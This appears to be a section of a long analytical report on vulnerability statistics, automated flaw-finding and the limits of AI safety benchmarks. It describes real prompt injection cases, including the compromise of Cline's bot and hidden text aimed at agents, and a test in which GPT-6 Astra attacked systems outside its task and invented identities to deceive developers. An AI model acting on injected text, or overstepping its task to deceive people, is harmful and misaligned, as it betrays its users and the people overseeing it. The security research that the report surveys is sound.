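The US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, individual flaws that attackers have definitely used, since November 2021. According to the security company Cyble, it grew from 1,239 entries at the end of 2024 to 1,484 at the end of 2025. The 245 additions, up from 187 in 2023 and 185 in 2024, included 24 flaws that ransomware gangs had used, as heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* reports.

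An unofficial dashboard, *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, showed 1,590 entries on 10 May 2026, 106 more than a little over four months earlier, a rate of about 300 a year. About a third of the entries added in 2023 and 2024 were flaws from earlier years, and Cyble reports that the number of older flaws added rose again in 2025.

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days, which it defines as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Charrier and colleagues count 90 for 2025, down from a record 100 in 2023 but up from 78 in 2024. The figures for past years keep rising as old attacks come to light. The first count for 2023 was 97, in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024), and the first for 2024 was 75, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025).

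*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the number of newly exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose less, from eight to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. Google attributes most of the growth to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had patches, possibly using AI tools to analyse the patches.

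None of these counts separates new attack classes from old ones. The closest evidence comes from Maddie Stone, who reviewed zero-days for Google's Project Zero team and looked for variants, her term for flaws closely related to ones already reported. Some variants existed because the original patch was incomplete.

*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* reported that a quarter of that year's zero-days were closely related to earlier flaws (Stone, 2021). In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 zero-days were variants of earlier flaws (Stone, 2022). For all of 2022, *The ups and downs of 0-days* reported that 17 of 41 were variants, and that more than a fifth of the year's zero-days were variants of flaws attackers had used in 2020 or 2021 (Stone, 2023).

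A flaw can belong to an old class without being a variant of any particular bug, so these percentages understate how familiar the attacks were. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022), only two of the 58 zero-days then known stood out as novel. Both were part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones that arrived in a message and needed no action from the victim. One used an ordinary integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The exploit impressed Stone's colleagues because it built a small working computer out of an image decoder's logical operations. The other zero-day used only logic errors, with no memory corruption, to escape Apple's restrictions on programs. Neither was clearly a new class by the tests used for Spectre and ColumnDisturb.

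### Prompt injection in 2025 and 2026

Prompt injection is recent enough to show how attackers start using a new class of attack. In its first few years, most known cases outside laboratories were pranks and small deceptions. Job applicants hid instructions in their CVs, and in 2025 scientists reportedly hid text in papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more serious attempt from December 2025. A web page advertising supposedly military sunglasses at a fake discount contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported real-world attempt of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working review system.

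Google looked for attempts more systematically in an archive of the public web, whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each text by purpose, and had people check the results. Most initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine attempts included pranks, advertising, and efforts to keep AI systems off a website. A few were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude, and Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

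The clearest case of real damage is from February 2026. Cline, a popular AI coding agent, had a Claude-powered bot that read bug reports from the public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reports that an unknown attacker used prompt injection against the bot as part of an attack that obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February somebody used them to release an unauthorised version that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. About 4,000 people downloaded it in the eight hours before Cline replaced it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no evidence that the attack exposed users' data, but the same access could have been used to install much more harmful software.

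Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) gives the dates for this one instance of prompt injection:

| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the bot | |
| 1 January 2026 | Researcher Adnan Khan privately reports the flaw | 11 |
| 9 February 2026 | Khan publishes it after getting no response | 39 |
| 17 February 2026 | Attacker publishes the unauthorised version | 8 |

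Cline removed the bot within half an hour of Khan's publication, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. The attack class had been public for more than three years by then, so the danger was known. The attack succeeded because Cline ignored a report and then made this mistake in the repair.

Later attempts targeted money and developers' machines, though the reports don't establish whether they succeeded. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails that combined an attachment designed to steal a password or install malware with hidden instructions that could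 make the recipient's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda, which found the campaign, did not say how widespread it was.

The same month, another security company described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was meant to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, install a malicious package, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

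Attempts at indirect prompt injection are easier to count than successes, because anyone can find the hidden text on a public web page, but only the agent's user or operator can see whether the agent obeyed it. Standard catalogues of software flaws may also never list a successful injection. Mascellino reports that Google tracked more than 1,500 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026 and could confirm that attackers had used a handful of them. That is reassuring about the software around AI models, but less informative about attacks made of ordinary text.

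### Do new classes matter if attackers prefer familiar bugs?

A sceptic could argue from this evidence that new attack classes get more attention than they deserve. Attackers mostly use known kinds of flaw, often in products whose owners have not installed an available patch. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, writes that attackers "will take the path of least resistance". He was describing a flaw in a phone graphics chip. The chip's designer had issued a fix, but phone makers, including Google, had not yet passed it on to their customers.

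The sceptic is right about what most organisations should do first. A company that installs patches slowly will gain more from installing them faster than from worrying about Spectre. But attackers' preference for familiar bugs depends on how easy they are to exploit compared with the alternatives, and defenders keep changing that. In 2019, 75% of the Windows zero-days that Stone's team tracked were in one component, Win32k. After Microsoft put more effort into protecting Win32k and older versions of Windows went out of use, attackers moved to other components, and Win32k's share fell to 20% in 2021.

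Browsers had a similar history. They accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, and the attacks that escaped a browser's restrictions that year went through the operating system or the device's hardware-specific software. Stone expected that if defenders made familiar flaws scarce enough, attackers would have to look for new classes. In 2021 she was disappointed to find that they didn't yet have to. Her finding is evidence that the old defences were poor, but we can't infer from it how attackers would behave against good ones.

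Attacks of a new class also take less effort after its discovery, as happened with format string flaws once programmers knew how to search for them. AI may speed this up. *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) describes an exploit that Google reported in May 2026 and believes was the first zero-day exploit criminals developed with AI. The program got around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and its tutorial-style comments and invented severity score suggested that a language model had helped write it. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google may have stopped them by finding it first. If AI also reduces the skill needed for Spectre or Rowhammer, the lack of recorded attacks so far will be a poor guide to whether criminals will use them in the future.

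Those records are also weak evidence about the past, because some attacks are hard to detect. SQL injection can leave strange commands in a database's logs. Spectre mainly reads memory and measures time, and a failed Rowhammer attack can look like a faulty memory chip. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that attackers have or haven't used a class, and believes that investigators would have detected any use with probability 10%. After years with no reports, the probability of secret use is still

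(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

If investigators would have detected secret use of Spectre with probability 90%, the answer falls to about 9%. The calculation implies only that the absence of reports should change an analyst's estimate very little. An analyst who starts with a low probability of secret use will also end with one.

In the past, experts have believed in attacks they couldn't show. Stone wrote that people had heard for years about iPhone attacks that needed no click before FORCEDENTRY provided a public example. In 2022 nobody publicly reported any new attacks of this kind, although security experts knew several attackers were using them, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*.

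The attackers most able to use an unfamiliar attack class also have the strongest reasons to hide it. Companies that sell spying tools to governments lose a valuable product when somebody discovers how it works. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to these companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Charrier and colleagues think better concealment may partly explain why they saw fewer attacks on browsers. They also warn that their count for routers and security appliances is probably too low, because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intrusions.

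Spectre and Meltdown may also have done little damage because defenders acted early. The major operating systems already had the main Meltdown fix when the attack became public, which removed the easiest way to exploit it. The lack of attacks therefore doesn't show how much damage the flaws could have done, because we can't observe what would have happened without the fixes.

Fixing a new attack class can slow computers even if no one ever uses the attack. The Meltdown fix slowed some workloads, and AMD's response to Rowhammer reduced memory performance. Some owners may have given up performance for protection they didn't need. A cloud company that runs strangers' programs side by side has a much stronger reason to accept the slowdown than the owner of a computer that runs only trusted software.

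Prompt injection leaves less room for that kind of choice. It costs almost nothing to attempt, and the possible gain grows as companies give agents access to money, email and software releases. There is also no single repair to pay for. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Anyone who runs an agent that reads strangers' text therefore has to pay for defences for as long as the agent is in use.

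## Can automated search find a failure class that nobody has named?

People discovered nearly all the attack classes described so far, often years after the attacks became possible. Automated search might find new classes sooner, because a computer can try far more inputs than a person. But a search program needs a rule for recognising a failure, and people can't write that rule for a kind of failure they haven't imagined.

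### Fuzzing and the oracle problem

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, but it rarely gets far into the program if those inputs are purely random. Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A random file passes all four checks about once in 4.3 billion tries (256⁴). A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches a new part, and makes further changes to it, so it can get the bytes right one at a time. If each try changes one of the four bytes at random, each byte takes about 4 × 256 tries to get right, and all four take about 4,000.

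A fuzzer can trigger a flaw and still miss it if the test oracle can't detect the failure. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed in 2014, let an attacker send a short message with a false length and get back up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory. The server usually didn't crash, so a fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have recorded a pass. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck found Heartbleed within hours by fuzzing the old version of OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it reads or writes outside the memory it should be using.

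AddressSanitizer would miss Spectre however long the fuzzer ran, because the forbidden read happens only in work that the processor discards. The program itself neither crashes nor reads out of bounds. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of writing a good rule for detecting failures.

One way around it is to state what must always be true instead of listing what can go wrong. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, which for secrets means that secret values must not affect anything an attacker can observe. If *x* is the public input and *s* and *s*′ are any two secrets, then

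observations(*x*, *s*) = observations(*x*, *s*′)

A tester can run a program twice, changing only the secret between runs, and compare everything the attacker could see. Any difference is a leak, even if nobody has named its cause.

### Four searches for leaks in processors

Revizor, which Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues presented in 2022, applies this idea to processors whose internal design is secret. It generates short random programs, runs each with many inputs, and records which parts of the cache change. Every fast processor leaks some information this way because ordinary reads leave data in the cache, so a tool that reported every difference would flag almost every program. Revizor therefore starts from a "contract", a model of the leaks that the tester already accepts. It reports a violation when two inputs that should leak the same information under the contract leave different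 traces in the real cache.

Revizor rediscovered Spectre on Intel processors without any description of it, using a contract that allowed only the leaks of normal execution. It also found two later attack families, MDS and LVI, and several previously unknown variants. The rediscoveries are slightly less impressive than they sound, because the tool's designers knew about the attacks and could choose suitable instructions to test. But a much faster version in 2023 found two leaks, involving string comparison and division, that both people and earlier tools had missed. In 2025 another version, which tested the boundaries between programs and the kernel, led AMD to disclose attacks it called transient scheduler attacks. These were new kinds of leak, but all belonged to the transient-execution family, which includes Spectre and Meltdown.

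Osiris (Weber and colleagues, 2021) searches for side channels by generating three short instruction sequences. The first puts the processor into a known state, the second may change that state, and Osiris times the third. If the third sequence's running time depends on whether the second ran, Osiris has found a side channel. Flush+Reload follows this three-step pattern.

Osiris found four new timing channels on Intel and AMD processors. One used the processor's random number generator to send up to 1,000 bits per second between virtual machines on different cores. This channel belongs to the old class of timing channels, but clearing or dividing the caches would not stop it.

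AutoCAT (Luo and colleagues, 2023) turns a cache attack into a guessing game. A victim program holds a secret, and the attacking program chooses which addresses to read, when to let the victim run and when to guess. Reinforcement learning rewards correct guesses, so the attacker learns useful sequences without being given examples. AutoCAT discovered StealthyStreamline, a new attack in a known class. It evades detectors that count events such as cache misses, and it leaks data up to 71% faster than the best earlier attacks of its type. The game rewarded any correct guess but allowed only moves involving the cache, so AutoCAT could not have discovered Spectre.

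VeriCHERI is a proof method, so it covers every possible input instead of a sample. Anna Lena Duque Antón and colleagues used it on CHERIoT Ibex, a small processor with CHERI, a hardware feature that limits which memory each part of a program can use. Earlier checks of CHERI processors compared a design with its instruction set specification, which doesn't describe timing. The CHERIoT project, which develops the processor, says VeriCHERI instead checks only four general properties about keeping data secret and protecting it from changes.

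Automated search found a leak in a processor that runs its instructions strictly in order. The attacker jumps to a forbidden address, and the processor fetches 32 bits from there before checking permission. Instructions on this processor are 16 or 32 bits long, and two bits at the start of each one show which. If those bits in the upper half of the fetched word mark the start of a 32-bit instruction, the processor spends an extra cycle fetching the rest before it raises an error. From this delay, the attacker can learn something about two bits of any word in memory.

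The developers fixed the flaw by making the processor behave the same way in both cases. VeriCHERI took at most 31 minutes to find each flaw or prove a corrected design secure. VeriCHERI's makers classify the leak as Meltdown-style because the processor uses forbidden data before the permission check takes effect. A search for Meltdown as first described would have skipped this chip, which has no out-of-order execution. The leak is therefore a new instance of a known class in an unexpected place, and good evidence that checking a general property can find flaws that a list of known attacks would miss.

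Even a general property depends on what the tester thinks an attacker can observe. In 2022, "Hertzbleed" showed that the data a processor handles affects its power use, which can affect its clock speed. A calculation can then take the same number of clock cycles for two secrets but different amounts of time, so a tool that counts cycles would report no leak.

### Searching language models for failures

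A general property is harder to write for a chatbot because whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning. Automated red teaming usually uses another model, the judge, to classify answers as harmful or not.

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. Later that year Perez and another group used models to write 154 sets of test questions. Some results were surprising, such as larger models more often repeating a user's own opinion back to them. But people had chosen which behaviour each set would test.

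A search that rewards only success tends to produce the same jailbreak over and over with small changes. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by using a grid with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a chosen cell, and the new prompt replaces the one already there if a judge considers it more effective. This method, called quality-diversity search, produces a wide variety of attacks, but it can't add a type of harm that nobody has listed.

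Curiosity-driven red teaming, also from 2024, gives the attacking model a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones. This rewards new wording and topics, but a prompt that differs in these ways can still use a known type of attack.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine several of these ideas. Their system gives each prompt a score of

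*w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*₆*V*₆

where each *V* measures how badly the model failed in one of six categories, such as reward hacking or leaking data, and each *w* is that category's importance. The search looks for the set of prompts with the highest total, but the set must also be diverse and cover the categories. With the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, it found 47 confirmed failures, compared with 12 for human experts.

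Wei and colleagues describe 12 of the failures as novel attack patterns, but these are new ways to cause failures in the six chosen categories. A prompt that caused a failure outside those categories would score close to zero on all six, so the search would not report a failure even if it kept the prompt for its unusual wording. Their detector is also right only 89% of the time.

Auditing agents can search more freely by holding long conversations with a model, inventing situations and following up on odd answers. In July 2025 Anthropic tested one on a model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when it could combine findings from many investigations. Anthropic could score the agent because it had planted the goal, but nobody has a known answer to check against when auditing an ordinary model.

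In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released that October, an auditing agent acts out scenarios with simulated users and tools, and a judge scores each conversation on a list of qualities such as deception. An update in January 2026 tried to make the scenarios harder for models to recognise as tests. While using Petri, Anthropic's researchers noticed models trying to report companies for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Whether this is a failure depends on what people want from a model, so no judge could decide without instructions that specify it.

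Some general properties do carry over to AI agents. For prompt injection, an equivalent of noninterference would be that untrusted text must not affect which actions an agent takes. A tester could check this without knowing any injection technique, by running the agent twice with different emails in the inbox and comparing what it does. But a useful assistant often should act on an email, so somebody would have to list which influences are acceptable, as with Revizor. The list would be much longer for ordinary language than it is for Revizor.

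### What AI found in software in 2026

Code gives an AI system a more reliable oracle than a judge's opinion, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. In 2026 AI systems found serious flaws in software that people had examined for decades. By the middle of the year, the finds that The Hacker News (2026) listed included a 23-year-old flaw in the kernel of OpenBSD, the system whose developers had reread their source code so carefully. The best-known discoveries came later:

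| Flaw | What goes wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|
| PHP memory limit | Cleanup code reads data that PHP has not finished building | Use of uninitialised data |
| PHP sessions | A process keeps an address after the memory there has passed to something else | Use-after-free |
| Java's Base64 decoder | A length falls below zero, and the decoder writes past the end of its array | Integer underflow and buffer overflow |
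| UEFI network boot | An oversized error message overruns a fixed space | Buffer overflow |

All four types were familiar long before 2026.

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, limits how much memory each request can use. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains that when a request exceeded the limit, PHP abandoned whatever function was asking for memory and jumped to its error handler. If that function was halfway through building a data structure, the cleanup code later treated the unfinished structure as complete. An attacker could control when the interruption happened by sending a form with the right number of parts and headers. The second flaw works differently, but *Picking apart PHP2Shell* (AndrewMohawk, 2026) shows that both end with PHP treating bytes crafted by the attacker as its own data.

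People had seen signs of the memory-limit problem for 22 years. *php2shell* (2026), by Calif, the security company that found the flaws with OpenAI and Wiz, recounts that Stefan Esser reported an attack on PHP's memory limit in 2004. In 2020 somebody reported that PHP left temporary files behind when it ran out of memory, which seemed harmless. Auditors came across the problem again in 2024 but didn't prove it could be exploited, and PHP's developers didn't fix it.

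Calif also says that every AI lab had audited PHP with AI before its own team began. The team succeeded within days by asking questions based on Esser's 2004 work. The AI did much of the searching, but a person who remembered that work told it where to look.

PHP's developers could not check that every function would survive an interruption, so they removed the jump. A function now finishes its work before PHP reports the error. The repair changed 390 files. In November they fixed 17 more flaws, seven of them critical. Bar (2026), in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, doesn't say whether AI found them, but lists four of the critical ones as use-after-free. One existed because October's repair to the session code was incomplete.

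The Java flaw took even less effort to find and exploit. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) says that Quang Luong found it in an hour and had a working exploit two hours later, for less than $200 of AI use. The input that triggers it is 64 copies of the letter A followed by an equals sign. Java sets aside 50 bytes for the result, miscalculates the remaining length as negative, and writes 62 bytes past the end. Otto (2026), in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, reports that the error is in handwritten processor instructions, which are meant to speed up decoding but bypass Java's usual memory checks.

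Condon (2026) thinks such announcements can look more like marketing than sober risk analysis, because exploiting the flaw takes a lot of work and particular hardware (*Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*). That is a fair complaint about the flaw's danger, but the discovery is just as impressive.

Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes the UEFI flaw, which is in the code that most servers run before their operating system starts. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google found the flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it separately in September by reading the code. Google used the flaw to start an unapproved operating system while Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, was on.

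Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that auditors had reviewed the code and others had fuzzed it. The flaw was a buffer overflow, which a fuzzer's usual oracle can detect, so the fuzzers had probably never sent the right message at the right moment. The AI was better at reaching a failure that people already knew how to recognise.

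### Has AI produced a new attack class?

The best candidate in ordinary software is HTTP/2 Bomb, which makes a web server run out of memory. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* credits the discovery to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. HTTP/2, a protocol for loading web pages, compresses the headers that accompany each request. One byte from the attacker can make the server set aside memory for a whole header, and one request can do this thousands of times. The attacker then stalls the connection so the server can't finish the request and free the memory.

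TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Codex helps discover HTTP/2 Bomb DoS attack* reports that one computer on a 100-megabit connection can use up more than 30 gigabytes of a server's memory within seconds. If the attack takes ten seconds, that connection carries at most 125 megabytes, so each byte sent would have to tie up about 240 bytes of memory. The attack worked against the default settings of five major servers, including nginx and Apache.

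The attack combines two techniques that were each about ten years old. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Codex Helps Expose Decades Old HTTP/2 Bomb Server Attack* (2026) notes that the 2015 header compression standard warned about memory exhaustion. The Calif researcher who announced the attack had reviewed that compression scheme years earlier and missed it. According to *OpenAI's Codex chained decade-old DoS attacks to crash web servers*, Luong calls the combination "obvious once you see it" but knows of nobody who had tried it on these servers.

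HTTP/2 Bomb is better described as a new attack that joins two known classes than as a new class. Spectre also combined known techniques, but it broke an unstated assumption, which HTTP/2 Bomb did not do. Limiting the number of headers in a request is also a familiar kind of repair. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 could be a stronger candidate, but the companies have not revealed the method.

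Outside ordinary software, the ring attack on KataGo is a stronger candidate for an unnamed failure class found by automated search. Researchers had already trained programs to beat other game-playing programs by confusing them, but the weakness in Go was new. The attacking network was trained only to win under the rules of Go, so it could find a strategy that no expert had described. A similarly open-ended search found adversarial images in 2013.

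Most AI audits of code have a narrower goal. For example, before an engineer sees a suspected flaw, Google's system checks whether an attacker could reach it. Maintainers need this filtering because false reports waste their time. But it favours flaws whose consequences people already know how to demonstrate, and a strange result with no known use could be treated the same way as PHP's memory-limit bug was after the 2024 audit.

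## Do AI evaluation suites test only for failures already imagined?

Like the designers of automated searches, the makers of AI evaluation suites decide in advance what counts as a failure. They also choose the questions, so a model can pass every test and still fail in a way they never considered.

### The argument, step by step

Some steps in the argument are matters of logic, and others depend on evidence:

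1. The makers of a suite choose its tests from a list of failure types. (Empirical)
2. The list contains only types that somebody has thought of. (Logical)
3. Some harmful types are missing from the list. (Empirical)
4. The suite is very unlikely to include an input that triggers a missing type, or its test oracle would not count the result as a failure. (Empirical)
5. A clean result limits the failure rate only for inputs drawn as the suite drew them, and only for failures that its oracle counts. (Logical)
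6. A model's results on the listed types don't predict its behaviour on the missing ones. (Empirical)
7. A clean result is therefore no evidence about the missing types. (Logical, if the earlier steps are true)

Suppose a suite contains 3,000 independent harmful requests, all of them short, and a model refuses every one. Since the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That limit holds only for short requests like those in the suite. Many-shot jailbreaking needs a long prompt full of examples, and the suite gives such prompts no weight at all. If *w* is the share of many-shot prompts in real use, the overall failure rate is

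(1 − *w*) × *f*ₛ + *w* × *f*ₘ

where *f*ₛ is the failure rate on short prompts and *f*ₘ the rate on many-shot prompts. The test limits *f*ₛ to 0.1% but leaves *f*ₘ anywhere between 0 and 100%. If one prompt in 100 is a many-shot prompt, the overall rate could be as high as 1.1%. An attacker who sends nothing else could succeed every time.

### What a clean result shows about rare harms

Even when a suite does sample a type of failure, a clean result may mean little if the failure is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many independent prompts a suite needs, all without a failure, to support different claims:

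| Claim | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds shift tenfold from this rate towards half of it | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold from this rate towards half of it | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass it 59% of the time. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a model's harm rate is 0.1% or half that. A clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

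((1 − 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.0005))⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

so its probability falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run cuts the probability of the higher one to about 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They can be good evidence about common harms, but the largest of the eight suites in the comparison has 2,100 prompts, too few for rare ones. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers have published few real estimates.

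The prompts must also be independent, but benchmark makers often write many from one template. If each template produces 25 prompts and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard rough correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 3,000 clean trials in the earlier example would then count as about 880, and the limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

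### What 210 benchmarks look for

The best evidence on how suites choose their tests comes from Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They sorted 210 safety benchmarks according to whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, using tests fixed in advance | 170 | Answers to a set list of jailbreaks |
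| New forms of risks that people expect | 33 | Programs that generate new jailbreaks |
| Risks that other fields have documented but AI safety tests usually omit | 5 | Worse performance on unfamiliar kinds of data |
| Risks that nobody foresaw | 2 | Harmful behaviour that emerges when several models interact |

About 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks. Also, 143 of the 210 use single exchanges, although attacks that continue over several messages often work much better.

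Yu and colleagues call their counts "indicative trends", and the exact numbers warrant some caution. Two of the five researchers first coded ten benchmarks to agree on definitions. All five then divided up the work, checked one another's coding and settled disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often the coders agreed. They stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer showed new patterns, so the 210 are not a random sample.

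The boundaries between the categories are debatable too. One of the two benchmarks in the last row is the set of tests that Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write, but people chose the behaviours to test, so it could easily belong in another row. But the search covered only research papers that mention benchmarks. Open-ended studies often don't use that word, and developers keep many of their own tests private. The review is good evidence that public benchmarks mostly test for known risks, but much weaker evidence about safety testing as a whole.

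### A model that looked safe in English

A list of harms also reflects the people who wrote it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model was written for and the population that uses the system. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, had a similar gap. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

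Gaikwad looked for a gap in AI testing by giving Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The model received them in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another model labelled its answers safe or unsafe. With 25 requests about copyright excluded, the model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts and to 35 of the 375 translated prompts (9.3%).

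This is a small experiment on one model, and no speaker of the five languages checked the labels. With zero failures in 75 English requests, the true English failure rate could still be nearly 4%. Gaikwad reports that a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 770 times, but that figure is valid only if the 375 prompts are independent, and they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The English score of zero also depends on leaving out the copyright requests, because the model did reproduce English song lyrics. Gaikwad had a fair reason to exclude them, since the model can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics and its failure to produce them isn't evidence about safety.

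Gaikwad's experiment revealed untested inputs, which supports a narrower claim than that evaluation suites miss failures nobody has imagined. The experiment used the same list of harms in every language, so it did not reveal a type of harm missing from the list. Researchers had also known since 2023 that translating a request could get past a model's safety training.

### Can a suite score the harm and ignore the attack?

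One reply is that a suite doesn't need to list attacks if it can detect harm however the attacker causes it. The program that beat KataGo is good evidence for this, because its makers rewarded it only for winning.

But Go has complete rules for who wins, while somebody has to decide what counts as harm from a chatbot. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the quantity an attack success rate estimates depends on three choices: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker pursues, and what resources and information the attacker has. A perfect judge settles only the first. In 2023 a judge would have recognised the harmful answers that many-shot jailbreaking produces, but the standard tests did not contain many-shot prompts.

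Scoring outcomes therefore helps most when a capable attacker is free to choose the inputs, because it can then reveal new ways of causing a known harm. It doesn't help detect harms that the judge's instructions leave out.

### Do open-ended testers get beyond the list?

Red teams and bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) can let people follow up on anything odd, but organisers often give them a list of what to look for. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three large public exercises that they hoped would find harms outside developers' own classifications. One enrolled 457 people in the United States but gave them three scenarios, such as getting a meal planner to recommend something harmful. Another asked testers to produce failures in six preset categories. The third covered nine countries and languages, which should reveal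 harms that an English-speaking team would miss, but its organisers had still chosen bias as the subject.

The people who tried to get a secret out of Fernando Irarrázaval's email assistant could use any attack, but they all had the same goal. Any bounty has this limitation if its sponsor decides what counts as a win.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra tried to solve extremely hard hacking problems. The testers had planted an easier way to get the answer, which involved attacking a supporting system outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did.

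The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then ran its own simulation, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. In some of them, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project or invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked targets outside its task in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

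OpenAI's score of zero was therefore a poor predictor of behavior in a very similar situation. But AISI based its simulation on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, so it too was testing for a known kind of failure.

A skilled team can still provide much stronger evidence than a fixed benchmark. Kaur describes a campaign that would find harm in 90% of attempts against a dangerous model and 10% of attempts against an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. For a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide the same evidence. But to estimate the 90%, the team has to try its method on a model known to have the problem. Nobody can build that model for a problem nobody has imagined, so nobody can calculate how reassuring an unsuccessful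 open-ended search should be.

### Do defences work against attacks they were not trained on?

If safety training teaches a model a general habit, such as respecting limits on its task, good results on the failures a suite tests for could predict good results on others. The argument would then fail at its sixth step.

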